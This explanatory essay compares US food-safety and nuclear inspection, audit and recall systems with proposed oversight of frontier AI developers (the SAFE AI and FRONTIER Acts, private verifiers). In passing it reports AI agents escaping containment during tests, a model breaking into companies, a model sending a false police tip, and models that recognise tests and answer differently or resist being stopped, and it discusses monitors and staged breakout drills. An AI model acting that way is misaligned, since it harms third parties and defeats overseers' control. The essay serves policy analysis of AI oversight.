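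The FDA, which oversees most other food, may not visit a factory for years. The law sets a minimum inspection frequency, which is higher for foods classed as high-risk, and state agencies do many of the inspections under contract. The difference is due more to history than to risk. Congress wrote the meat law in 1906, after an outcry over filthy slaughterhouses, and passed a separate law for other foods. As a result, a government inspector visits a frozen pepperoni pizza factory every shift, while a factory that makes cheese pizza may go years without an inspection.

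Occasional inspections can miss serious problems, as they did at the peanut company behind the salmonella outbreak of 2008 and 2009. State inspectors had visited its Georgia plant on the FDA's behalf but did not see the company's own laboratory results, some of which showed salmonella in products that it shipped anyway. The FDA obtained those records only after people had fallen ill, and had to invoke a bioterrorism law to get them.

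Even frequent inspection fails if nobody acts on the findings. In the year before a deadly listeria outbreak in 2024, inspectors at a Boar's Head meat plant in Virginia repeatedly recorded mold, insects and leaks, but the plant kept operating. The nuclear process guards against this somewhat better, because a nuclear plant with a bad enough grade automatically gets more inspectors.

The Agriculture Department also now lets many poultry and pork plants have their own employees remove defective carcasses before a federal inspector looks at the rest. Supporters say this frees inspectors to check for bacteria, which nobody can see on a carcass. Critics say it leaves too few inspectors on a faster line, and that the employees who replace them may hesitate to slow their employer's production. The same tradeoff would arise if AI companies let an inspector review the output of the companies' own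 monitoring systems instead of watching the agents directly.

### Why investigators stand apart

An inspector checks whether a company is following the rules, while an accident investigator tries to find out why people were hurt, and the cause may be bad rules or something the inspector missed. For this reason Congress made the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents, fully independent of the Transportation Department in the 1970s. The board can demand documents and testimony but can't write rules or impose fines. It publishes an accident's probable cause and makes recommendations, and the law bars the use of its conclusions in lawsuits for damages.

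The National Transportation Safety Board often needs the manufacturer's help, since few other people understand the aircraft. It lets the company's engineers help collect the facts but not interpret them. After a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 in flight in January 2024, Boeing discussed details of the investigation with reporters, and the board cut off the company's access to the evidence. In its final report, the board blamed Boeing's management of its factory and criticized the Federal Aviation Administration, which was supposed to oversee that factory.

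The United States has no equivalent board for nuclear power. The NRC investigates serious events itself, using staff who did not oversee the plant. After the Three Mile Island accident, an internal investigation was not enough, so President Carter appointed an outside commission and Congress gave it the power to compel testimony. The commission found serious faults in the plant's owner, the reactor's manufacturer and the NRC itself, which would have found it hard to write such a report about its own work.

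### The proposals for AI

The most detailed federal plan for putting people on site is the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act. It is unrelated to the Linux Foundation's SAFE exchange for sharing AI failures. Two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives published an outline on November 19, 2026. The Republican, Celeste Maloy, says the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The three released a draft on December 2, according to a statement carried by Targeted News Service.

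Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the draft would embed government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Internal use matters because a developer may use its most capable model to write code and run experiments for months before the public sees it. Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would leave this testing to independent private organizations. The version of the FRONTIER Act that the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) summarized in July would require each of the largest developers to retain a government-licensed verifier.

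PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that California lawmakers want independent auditors stationed at the companies building the most advanced models.

The NRC's resident inspectors watch how the operator tests and runs a reactor rather than test it themselves. The failures of 2026 suggest that AI needs inspectors like these at least as much as it needs evaluators who test models. Anthropic took about two months to notice that its model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Testing the model beforehand might have shown that it could do this, but only someone watching the company's daily work could have seen that the company was not catching it.

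Several of the year's breakouts also happened during tests, before any decision about release, so an evaluator who arrived for the final examination would have been too late for them. Gemini broke into three companies while an outside lab was testing it, which shows that bringing in outsiders doesn't make a test safe. The evaluators' own test environments would need an inspector too.

Hashim and colleagues think timing is the bill's biggest weakness. Emergency powers would take effect almost at once, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, those measures would start in September 2028, by which time developers would probably have replaced every model they sell today. Some delay is unavoidable, because the government has to hire evaluators and decide what they should look for. But a few people with access to safety records could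 start much sooner, even if the standards for grading their findings came later.

### An inquiry by consent

AI has no accident investigation board, so the inquiry into the Hugging Face breach was voluntary. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, conducted it with OpenAI's consent. In a brief for GovAI, Kara criticized such inquiries for their limited scope.

OpenAI has also conducted its own investigation of the breach. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that the models were running with reduced safeguards to allow full testing of their hacking abilities, and presents the episode as evidence that the whole industry needs stronger standards. That may well be right, but an independent investigator would also want to know who at OpenAI approved the reduced safeguards, what that person knew about the barriers around the test, and whether anyone had objected. Answering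 these questions can require private messages and interviews with reluctant employees, and a company has little reason to provide either voluntarily.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organizations complained in a September letter to the Senate that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They also wrote that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and asked for independent evaluations that companies could not refuse. One signatory, FAR.AI, tests models for developers and so has some experience of working within limits that a company sets.

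Voluntary inquiries can start immediately, and a company may speak more freely to a nonprofit it trusts than to an official with subpoena power. But such inquiries work best with companies that have the least to hide. A developer that expected a damning report could choose a friendlier investigator, narrow the questions, or refuse altogether, and the public would have no way to tell whether its record was clean or had not been examined.

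A public investigator for AI would need the power to demand records and interview staff, and a rule requiring companies to preserve the relevant logs and model versions as soon as an incident becomes known. It should also be separate from the body that runs the embedded evaluators. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Department would set the standards, test models against them and decide whether to block a release. If a model that passed went on to cause a disaster, the department would have a strong incentive to conclude that nobody could have foreseen it.

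The transport board publishes basic facts within weeks but often takes more than a year to finish a report. AI developers would need urgent recommendations sooner, because they might retire the model under investigation before the final report appeared.

### What there is to look at

A nuclear inspector can read a pressure gauge and compare it with the limit in the plant's license. An AI inspector has few such measurements and no license to compare them with. In June the Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that the most important requirements in a proposed federal framework relied on things that did not yet exist, including methods for evaluating severe risks, measures of loss of control and a supply of certified assessors. It expected these to take years to develop.

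Still, much of a resident inspector's work at a nuclear plant is checking, without instruments, whether people do what they said they would do. Most of those checks have a counterpart at an AI company.

| What a nuclear resident checks | What an inspector could check at an AI company | What the AI check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Whether backup equipment is ready to run | Whether staff can stop an agent, and how quickly, in an unannounced drill | An agent that resists being stopped |
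| Temporary changes to the plant | Which safeguards are off for a test, who approved that, and when they come back on | Changes that nobody recorded |
| The backlog of repairs | Known safety problems, and how long each has been open | Problems that staff discuss but never log |
| How the crew responds to alarms | Which alerts from the monitoring system staff dismissed, and why | Behavior that triggers no alert |
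| How the crew handles a simulated emergency | How staff handle a staged breakout | How they would behave if they did not suspect a drill |

The second row might have mattered at OpenAI. An inspector could have seen that a test of hacking abilities was about to run with weaker safeguards than usual, and asked what would contain the models if they tried to get out. She could have done this without predicting what the models would do.

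The fourth row shows why it helps to have an inspector on site every day. Suppose a monitoring system raises thousands of alerts a day and 2 percent of the staff's dismissals are mistakes. An inspector who rechecks 50 random dismissals on a one-day visit has about a 64 percent chance of finding at least one mistake. If she rechecks 50 a day for a working week, the chance is over 99 percent, and she will probably find about five, enough to start looking for what they have in common. She would also notice if the company changed the system during the week so that it raised half as many alerts.

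The SAFE AI Act might give inspectors something they can measure more directly. Hashim and colleagues report that NIST's AI testing center could require companies to stay within limits on how fast their models' abilities grow or on development inputs such as computing power. To check computing power, an inspector could compare a data center's records and electricity use with what the company had declared, which is probably as direct a measurement as AI oversight will get. Growth in ability is harder to verify because the result depends on which tests are chosen and whether the model performs as well as it can on them.

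Inspectors might also be able to grade their findings with decision charts like the NRC's. The NRC's method for reactor equipment won't work, because nobody can calculate how much a disabled monitor adds to the risk of catastrophe. A chart could instead ask whether the failed safeguard was the last one, how long it was out of action, whether the model it contained could do serious damage, and whether the company found the problem itself. Inspectors at different companies would then give similar lapses roughly the same grade, even if they couldn't say how dangerous the lapses had been.

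### Finding inspectors and keeping secrets

Few people know enough about frontier models to tell a good safety decision from a bad one, and most of them already work for a developer. Developers pay experienced researchers far more than ordinary federal salaries allow. Congress has let bank regulators set their own pay because they compete with banks for staff. It could do the same for an AI regulator, though the regulator probably couldn't match what the richest developers offer.

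The table above suggests a partial answer, since checking whether staff recorded a change or answered an alarm takes persistence and some engineering knowledge, but not the ability to train a frontier model. Resident nuclear inspectors are generalists who can call in specialists, and an AI inspectorate could keep its few experts in a central team that supports inspectors at every company. Those inspectors would still need to know enough to recognize when an explanation makes no sense.

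Rotating inspectors is more awkward in AI than in nuclear power, where an inspector has dozens of sites to move between. There are only about half a dozen frontier developers, so an inspector who moved every three years would know the secrets of three rivals within a decade. The larger temptation may be the prospect of a job at the company she inspects. If it would pay several times her salary, she has a strong reason to go easy on the company. A waiting period before she could take such a job would help, but it would also deter some of the people the government most needs to hire.

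Federal employees already face criminal penalties for disclosing trade secrets. Companies could further reduce the risk of leaks by letting inspectors read records and run tests only on company machines, so that model weights never left the company. A company would be right to object to letting inspectors copy the weights, because that would make the inspectors attractive targets for foreign spies. It would have a much weaker case for withholding its safety test results, which are comparable to the peanut company's laboratory reports.

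The speed of AI development makes most borrowed practices less suitable, but it strengthens the case for on-site inspectors. A report on a reactor can stay accurate for years because the reactor stays the same. An annual inspector's report on an AI company might be out of date within a week if engineers replaced the safeguards it described, and only an inspector who was still there would find out.

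## Hazard plans and private audits

An inspector at a reactor can check the plant against its license, while an inspector at a food factory usually checks it against a hazard plan, in which the company lists what could make its product dangerous and how it will control each danger. Since 2023, frontier AI developers have published similar documents, usually called safety frameworks. Food companies and AI developers also hire private auditors to check their work. Two food auditors gave excellent marks to companies whose products soon killed people.

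### A hazard plan for hamburgers

Most hazard plans follow a method called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). The food company Pillsbury developed it with NASA and the US Army in the 1960s to keep astronauts from getting food poisoning. Pillsbury controlled the steps of production rather than relying on tests of the finished food, because testing destroys the food and the company would have had to test much of each batch to be confident about the rest. The Agriculture Department required the method in meat and poultry plants in 1996, and Congress extended its principles to school kitchens in 2004.

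HACCP has seven principles. A school kitchen that cooks hamburgers from raw ground beef might apply them like this:

1. Analyze the hazards. Raw beef can carry salmonella or dangerous strains of E. coli. Grinding spreads bacteria from the surface through the whole patty, so browning the outside is not enough.
2. Find the critical control points, the steps where control is essential. Refrigeration slows the bacteria, but cooking is the only step that kills them.
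3. Set a critical limit, the measured value that separates acceptable from unacceptable. The FDA's model food code calls for 155°F for 17 seconds, and the kitchen applies this to the center of the patty.
4. Monitor. The cook puts a thermometer into the thickest patty of each batch and watches the clock.
5. Correct. If the thermometer reads 149°F, the batch stays on the grill. If someone discovers the mistake after lunch has started, the kitchen throws out the remaining patties and finds out what went wrong.
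6. Verify. A manager checks that the thermometer reads 32°F in ice water, watches the cook from time to time, and reviews the plan if the kitchen starts buying thicker patties.
7. Keep records of each batch's time and temperature, and of every correction.

The 17 seconds come from measurements of how fast bacteria die. At a constant temperature, each equal stretch of time kills the same share of the bacteria that are left:

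Survivors = starting number × 10^(−t/D)

Here t is the cooking time and D is the time needed to kill 90 percent of the bacteria. The code's target is five tenfold reductions in 17 seconds at 155°F, so D is about 3.4 seconds. That would cut 100,000 bacteria to about one. After 10 seconds, about 115 would still be alive. Cooler meat needs longer, so the code also accepts 150°F for one minute or 145°F for three minutes. The cook doesn't need to know the arithmetic, and an inspector can read the log months later and see whether she met the limit.

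Limits based on measurements can still be too low. Before the Jack in the Box outbreak, the FDA recommended cooking hamburgers to 140°F. Washington State, where most of the victims fell ill, had already raised its requirement to 155°F, but the chain had not complied. The FDA raised its recommendation after the outbreak.

### Did the plans prevent illness?

Meat became cleaner after the 1996 rule. The Agriculture Department found salmonella in 7.5 percent of ground beef samples before the rule and in fewer than 3 percent by 2002. The effect on illness is less clear. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the infection rate for the E. coli strain from the Jack in the Box outbreak was 44 percent lower in 2010 than in 1996 to 1998, and the rate for listeria was 38 percent lower, but the rate for salmonella had not changed significantly. Salmonella also spreads through eggs,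 vegetables and pets, which the meat rule did not cover.

HACCP doesn't fully explain the decline in E. coli infections either. In 1994 the department had banned the sale of raw ground beef containing that strain, and large restaurant chains had begun testing their suppliers' meat. The steepest fall in contamination came after 2002, when the department told beef plants to reconsider whether their plans dealt with the strain. Many plans had satisfied the HACCP rule for years without treating the strain as a likely hazard, even though it had prompted the rule. The share of ground beef samples that tested positive then fell from about 0.8 percent to about 0.2 percent in two years.

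The evidence is somewhat better for fruit juice, which got its own HACCP rule in 2001, because fewer other things changed. The economists Travis Minor and Matt Parrett estimated in 2017 from outbreak records that the rule prevented several hundred illnesses a year.

Some meat inspectors feared they would end up checking paperwork instead of meat, and joked that HACCP stood for "have a cup of coffee and pray". The 1996 rule added salmonella tests to guard against this, so that the department could see whether a company's plan was working. When a Texas beef grinder repeatedly failed the tests, the department tried to withdraw its inspectors, which would have closed the plant. The department kept the tests but lost much of its power to act on them in 2001, when a federal appeals court ruled that it could not withdraw inspectors on the test results alone. The court reasoned that the bacteria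 might have arrived in the meat the plant bought.

### Safety frameworks as hazard plans

Few people, if any, have proposed HACCP for AI by name. The Ada Lovelace Institute's briefing covers the food regulator's mission and resources, but not how a factory plans for hazards. The comparison below therefore does not rest on an existing proposal.

In a safety framework, an AI company lists the dangers its models could pose, sets capability thresholds at which each danger becomes serious, and says what it will do when a model reaches one. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. A model reached the "high" threshold for biology if it could meaningfully help a novice make a known biological threat. OpenAI promised not to release such a model without sufficient safeguards. A model that reached the next threshold,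 "critical", would also need safeguards during development.

The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), would require large developers to have frameworks. Each framework would have to explain how the developer sets thresholds, tests models against them, and uses the results to decide whether to release a model or use it internally. It would also have to cover how the developer secures model weights, responds to incidents, and uses outside assessors.

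| HACCP principle | Counterpart in a safety framework | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Analyze the hazards | List of severe dangers | The company may leave one out, as beef plants did |
| Find the critical control points | Decisions to release a model or use it internally | An agent can escape during testing, before either decision |
| Set critical limits | Capability thresholds | Mostly words that need interpretation |
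| Monitor | Tests of each new model | New tools or instructions can change what a model can do after the test |
| Correct | Stronger safeguards, or a delay | The company decides whether the safeguards are sufficient |
| Verify | Review by outside assessors | The company usually chooses them |
| Keep records | Published reports on tests and safeguards | Outsiders see only part of the evidence |

The difference is bigger in the third row. When a patty falls short of 155°F, a safeguard has failed, whereas a developer whose model crosses a capability threshold has learned that a hazard exists, much as a cook learns that raw beef can carry E. coli. The AI counterpart of a cooking temperature would be a minimum standard for how well the safeguard works, such as the largest share of weapons requests that a filter may let through. Frameworks usually describe the safeguards in words and leave such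 numbers to the developer's judgment.

Developers can also change the limits. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it announced this and concluded that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully. A restaurant is not allowed to cook hamburgers to a lower temperature just because a competitor does. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that made a major change to its framework would have 30 days to publish a justification. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements, but whether these would prevent a weaker threshold depends on rules that have not been written yet.

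In their September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups also asked that the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. Food law divides this work sensibly between the company, which writes the hazard plan because it knows its own operations, and the regulator, which decides how safe the food has to be.

### What a limit rests on

A cooking limit depends on a short chain of evidence. Laboratories put bacteria in beef, heat it and count the bacteria that survive. The same strain in the same kind of meat will die at about the same rate next year, and it doesn't behave differently because it is being tested.

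There are many more steps between an AI test result and harm. Suppose a model answers 80 percent of the questions in a test about growing viruses. The developer still has to judge whether those answers would help a novice in a laboratory, whether someone with bad intentions would try, how often the model's safeguards would stop that person, and what would happen if they failed. Nobody has measured most of these steps, and the test score itself may be misleading if the model recognizes the test and answers differently. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that building evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know remains "notoriously difficult", and that people do not agree on which risks matter most or how they might arise.

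In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold for help with weapons, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. A cook who doubts the thermometer would likewise leave the burgers on longer. Acting as if the threshold has been crossed is a good rule when the extra precautions are easy to take, but it works less well when the required response is to stop developing a model, because the company then has a strong reason to conclude that the model has not crossed the threshold.

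Safeguards are easier to measure than danger, so numerical limits suit them better. Suppose a developer runs the staged tests of its monitoring system, described earlier, every Monday and commits to catching at least 95 percent of 200 attempts. One week the system misses 18. A system that truly caught 95 percent would miss 18 or more only about 1 percent of the time. As the plan requires, staff cut the agents' internet access until they find the cause, then record what they did. An auditor could check in June whether staff followed the plan after a failure in January. The 95 percent limit would be somewhat arbitrary, and the test would not cover attempts that nobody had thought to stage, but the auditor could still compare the result with the developer's commitment.

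The Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 extended hazard planning to most other food factories but allowed a wider range of "preventive controls", including cleaning, keeping allergens apart, and checking suppliers. A factory has to show that it carried out these controls and that they are adequate, but it doesn't need a numerical critical limit for each. This looser model suits AI better than strict HACCP. A developer could set numerical limits where it can measure something, such as how fast staff can stop an agent, and use written procedures elsewhere.

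The FRONTIER Act sets a standard that is much harder to measure. A developer's precautions would be acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. That is a reasonable goal for a legislature, but an auditor can't check it the way she would check a cooking temperature. Two competent auditors could disagree about whether the same model might cure diseases, or how many, and a developer would naturally prefer the more optimistic auditor.

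### High marks before two outbreaks

Kellogg and other customers of the Peanut Corporation of America, a peanut processor, wanted evidence that its Georgia plant was clean, so the company paid a private firm, AIB International, to audit the plant. In March 2008 the auditor gave it the firm's highest grade, "superior". Salmonella from the company later caused an outbreak, in 2008 and 2009, that sickened at least 714 people and may have contributed to nine deaths.

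The company had good reason to hide its positive salmonella tests from the auditor, who was also unlikely to find the problem himself. *The New York Times* reported that he was an expert in fresh produce and did not know salmonella readily contaminated peanuts, and that the audit did not require him to test for it. Nestlé had sent its own auditors to the same plant in 2002 and decided not to buy from it. Nestlé would have suffered if its auditors had missed something, whereas AIB was working for the plant.

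Jensen Farms grew and packed cantaloupes in Colorado. In July 2011 an auditor gave its packing operation 96 points out of 100, a score also rated "superior". The farm had hired the auditing company Primus Labs, which subcontracted the audit to another firm. The first victim fell ill within a week of the audit. Listeria on the melons infected 147 people, and 33 died.

The Jensen auditor noted one of the warning signs in his report, which was that the farm washed its melons in water without disinfectant. But the checklist did not treat this as a failure, so it hardly affected the score. FDA investigators later found pools of water on the floor and equipment that was hard to clean. A more independent auditor with the same checklist might have given much the same score.

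The Food Safety Modernization Act was largely a response to the peanut outbreak and others like it. President Obama signed it in January 2011, before the cantaloupe outbreak, but the FDA did not finish the main rules for factories and farms until 2015. The law required hazard plans, gave the FDA better access to company records, and set minimum frequencies for its inspections. It also created a system of accredited auditors for imported food. These auditors must follow rules on conflicts of interest and notify the FDA at once if they find a serious danger to public health.

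The law did not create a similar license for private auditors of American plants. It may have increased demand for them, since a factory that relies on a supplier to control a serious hazard must generally have that supplier audited every year. The supplier can still hire and pay the auditor.

The best evidence on whether it matters who chooses and pays an auditor comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories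 cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much each contributed, but it suggests that auditors are far more honest when the companies they audit no longer choose and pay them.

### The auditors AI companies are about to hire

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which signed an accord with the White House in September, have until December 31, 2026, to hire an external safety auditor. They agreed on the dates with the White House's Super Intelligence Force on December 3, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The companies must also form internal teams to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of December. By January 31 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have independent board committees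 meet to review compliance.

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, calls the accord nonbinding, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order of the deadlines is also odd, since a company may hire its auditor a month before it has standards to audit. Hiring early could let the auditor improve the standards before the company adopts them, but it could also let a company that wants an easy audit pick a friendly auditor and then write standards it is sure to meet.

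The MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would make checks by private organizations compulsory. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether it followed its own framework. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need an "independent verification organization", licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework was good enough.

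| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peanut and cantaloupe audits | The company, to satisfy buyers | The company | No government agency |
| White House accord | The developer | Presumably the developer | Nobody named so far |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | The developer | The developer, but not according to the result | No license; the public can read an edited report |
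| FRONTIER Act, verifier | The developer, among licensed organizations | The bill does not say; presumably the developer | The Commerce Department, which can revoke the license |

The yearly audit has the same weakness as the cantaloupe audit. If a framework doesn't cover agents that escape during tests, a company can follow it perfectly and still let one escape. But the bill bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and it requires the auditor to have experience in frontier model safety. That requirement would exclude auditors from the wrong field, like the produce expert who audited the peanut plant.

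The rules for verifiers fix more of the problems seen in food safety. A developer would have to open its records, systems and staff to the verifier, including those concerning internal use of its models. The verifier would have to report any serious limit on its access. Its reports, due at least every six months, would go to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold a bad one. The developer would have 14 days to say how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would then have a week to say whether that was enough. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

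Competition among verifiers is central to the idea. The advocacy group Fathom promotes it, arguing that AI changes too fast for fixed rules, and its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece by a Fathom author, traces the model back a decade and says that bills and pilots based on it are advancing in several states. Under the FRONTIER Act, each verifier would propose its own tests and measures, and the government would approve them before granting a license. Rival verifiers might invent better tests, but they might also compete to be the easiest to satisfy, since developers would choose among them.

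The small number of customers makes this worse. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that about five companies would need a verifier. A food auditor that loses a peanut plant as a client has many others, but a verifier with two clients would lose about half its income from this work if it angered one of them.

Freedman's "accountable" also needs qualifying. After the cantaloupe outbreak, victims and their families sued Primus Labs as well as the farm, and the cases ended in settlements. The bill would protect a licensed verifier from almost any lawsuit over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct. An earlier draft from June also had a liability shield, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, but would have left licensing to the states.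 Some protection may be justified, because few organizations would take the work if one missed flaw could cost them billions. But under the bill, a verifier that was merely careless would risk little more than losing its license.

Even that threat could encourage verifiers to list every conceivable problem in every report. A verifier whose approved models turned out to be unsafe could keep its license if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This protects honest verifiers, but a developer that receives hundreds of recommendations might miss the few important ones.

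The bill is far from becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that the bill has been with House committees since July. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports it. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, the licensing rules would be due that September, and the largest developers would have a year after the first license to retain a verifier. Even if the department granted that license immediately, the first report might not arrive until March 2029. Illinois's SB 315 also requires third-party audits.

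Two other proposals deal with parts of the problem. The VET AI Act would have NIST write voluntary guidelines for outside checks on AI and set up a committee to recommend criteria for certifying the people who do them, according to the Office of Sen. Capito's *Capito, Hickenlooper Reintroduce Bipartisan Bill to Boost AI Standards, Create Guidelines*. Certification could keep out auditors who do not know the field, but it would not change who pays them.

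The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) comes closer to addressing who funds oversight. It discusses a June 2026 executive order on models with advanced hacking abilities, under which the director of the NSA sets the classified threshold and decides which models cross it. The federation objects that nobody outside could catch a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already do secure work for the government and do not depend on developers' money. They could also audit developers, although they would be less independent of the agencies that fund them.

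Congress could borrow most of the Gujarat design without giving up private verifiers. The FRONTIER Act already lets the government order an extra assessment to check a verifier's findings, which resembles the repeat measurements. It also charges large developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them. A larger fee could also pay for the verifiers, and the Commerce Department could assign one to each developer and change the assignments every few years. Developers would object that they could not choose whom to trust with their secrets. The department could let each developer reject one candidate for a stated reason, such as work for a competitor, and still make the final choice.

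## Tracing and recalling a product

When a hazard plan fails and no auditor notices, dangerous food reaches shops and kitchens. Someone then has to work out which food is making people ill, find where it went, and get it back. An AI company can withdraw a model from its own servers faster than a food company can remove a product from shops, but it can't retrieve a model that people have downloaded.

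### How investigators detect an outbreak

Two people in different states who eat the same contaminated salad will probably see different doctors, neither of whom has reason to suspect an outbreak. Bacterial DNA can connect the cases. A public health laboratory reads the genome of the bacteria from each patient and uploads it to PulseNet, a network run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Bacteria copy their DNA with few errors, so two samples with nearly identical genomes probably have a recent common source. Once several matching samples arrive, officials interview the patients and look for a food that they ate more often than healthy people do.

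Officials typically need three to four weeks after someone falls ill with salmonella or E. coli to link that person to an outbreak. Some germs are harder to match, such as Cyclospora, a parasite that contaminated iceberg lettuce served by Taco Bell and others in the summer of 2026. According to the CDC's *Investigation Update* (2026), investigators compared selected genetic markers instead of whole genomes, and a case can take up to six weeks to reach the agency.

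The first illnesses in that outbreak began on June 14. By July 13 the CDC knew of more than 400 cases in four states. Michigan officials analyzed what 190 patients had eaten at Taco Bell and found that 90 percent of those interviewed had eaten iceberg lettuce. The supplier, Taylor Farms de Mexico, announced a recall on July 17, nearly five weeks after the first illnesses. The final count was 12,883 confirmed cases, at least 570 hospitalizations and two deaths. Even a few days' delay mattered, because more than 1,000 people were infected in a single day at the peak, before the recall.

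The Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration's Food Traceability Rule* (2026) says that the FDA has investigated more than 50 outbreaks since 2024 and that nobody has identified the food responsible for at least 10 of them.

### One step back, one step forward

Under a 2002 law, most American food companies must record who supplied each food and who received it next. Farms and restaurants are exempt. Investigators start from several places where patients ate and follow these records back to a common source.

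The Congressional Research Service gives a simplified example with two restaurants and a grocery store. One restaurant bought from two distributors. The first distributor's records lead straight to a grower, while the second's lead through a repacker and a packer to a different grower. The records of the other restaurant and the store also lead to the first grower, which makes it the likely source.

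The method works poorly when companies mix supplies. A distributor's records may show that it bought lettuce from four farms in a week and delivered it to 60 restaurants, but not which restaurants got which farm's lettuce. The FDA's Food Traceability Rule addresses this with lot codes. Whoever first packs a food on the agency's high-risk list, such as leafy greens or soft cheese, must give the lot a code. The code stays with the lot until a company chops or repackages the food. That company then assigns a new code and links it to the old one. During an outbreak, companies must generally send the FDA a sortable spreadsheet within 24 hours.

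Companies do not have to do any of this yet. The original deadline was January 20, 2026. The FDA proposed moving it to July 20, 2028, and Congress then barred enforcement before that date, according to the agency's *FSMA Final Rule on Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods*. After the lettuce outbreak, a group of consumer organizations asked Congress to undo the delay (Beach, 2026, *Coalition wants Congress to rescind delay of food traceability rule*). The FDA has since produced draft guidance that would instead reduce some companies' duties (Beach, 2026, *FDA meeting seeks to gather input on exemptions from Food Traceability Rule*).

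The rule could become even weaker. Marler (2026), in *The Traceability Rule dies or lives on Dec. 11*, points out that Congress also told the FDA to find "additional flexibilities" in lot tracking, which he considers the only part of the rule that speeds up an investigation. Congress could keep or drop that instruction in the funding bill due by December 11. Marler is a lawyer for many of the lettuce victims, so he has an interest in the matter. He says missing lot codes likely caused much of the delay in tracing the lettuce.

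Poor tracing also makes recalls larger than they need to be. Taylor Farms said that the FDA's investigation pointed to one farm, which grew less than 1 percent of America's iceberg lettuce, but the company removed all its iceberg lettuce from central Mexico. It did so without a confirmed positive test, and no product sample had tested positive by July 19, according to CIDRAP's *After withdrawing false-positive test, FDA says Taylor Farms lettuce still a focus* (2026). The evidence against the lettuce came from patients' memories and company records, which is common when people have already eaten the suspect food.

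### Who decides

The company almost always decides whether to recall a product, often after the FDA recommends it. *An Analysis of Food Recalls in the United States, 2002–2023* (DeBeer, Blickem and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 35,000 FDA-supervised recalls. Germs and allergens caused about 76 percent of them. A company can discover an allergen problem without any outbreak, for example by noticing that it put the wrong label on a batch of cookies.

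Since 2011 the FDA has also been able to order a recall, but only if it finds a reasonable probability that a food is contaminated or mislabeled in a way that breaks the law, and that the food will cause serious illness or death. According to the FDA's *Annual Report on the Use of Mandatory Recall Authority*, the agency first gives the company a chance to recall the food voluntarily. If the company refuses, the agency can order it to stop distributing the food and to warn others in the supply chain. The agency must then offer the company a hearing within two days before it can order the recall itself. Infant formula has separate rules. The Agriculture Department cannot order a meat recall, but it can seize meat and withdraw its inspectors.

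The FDA has used its power to order a recall once, in 2018, against a company whose supplements contained salmonella. The supplements were made from kratom, a plant with opioid-like effects. DeBeer and colleagues mention two other orders that quickly turned into voluntary recalls. The power may still matter more than its rare use suggests, because a company has less reason to refuse a voluntary recall when it knows the agency can force one.

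In mid-March 2026, the FDA asked Raw Farm, a California dairy, to recall its raw cheddar. Investigators linked the dairy to nine E. coli infections, many of them in small children. Raw Farm refused, then agreed under protest about two weeks later, according to CIDRAP's *Probe into multistate E coli outbreak involving raw milk is over*. Food Safety News (2026) quotes a congressman who complained that the FDA had left the decision to the company. The Congressional Research Service's *Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Response* (2026) suggests that Congress might consider deadlines for companies to comply with recall requests.

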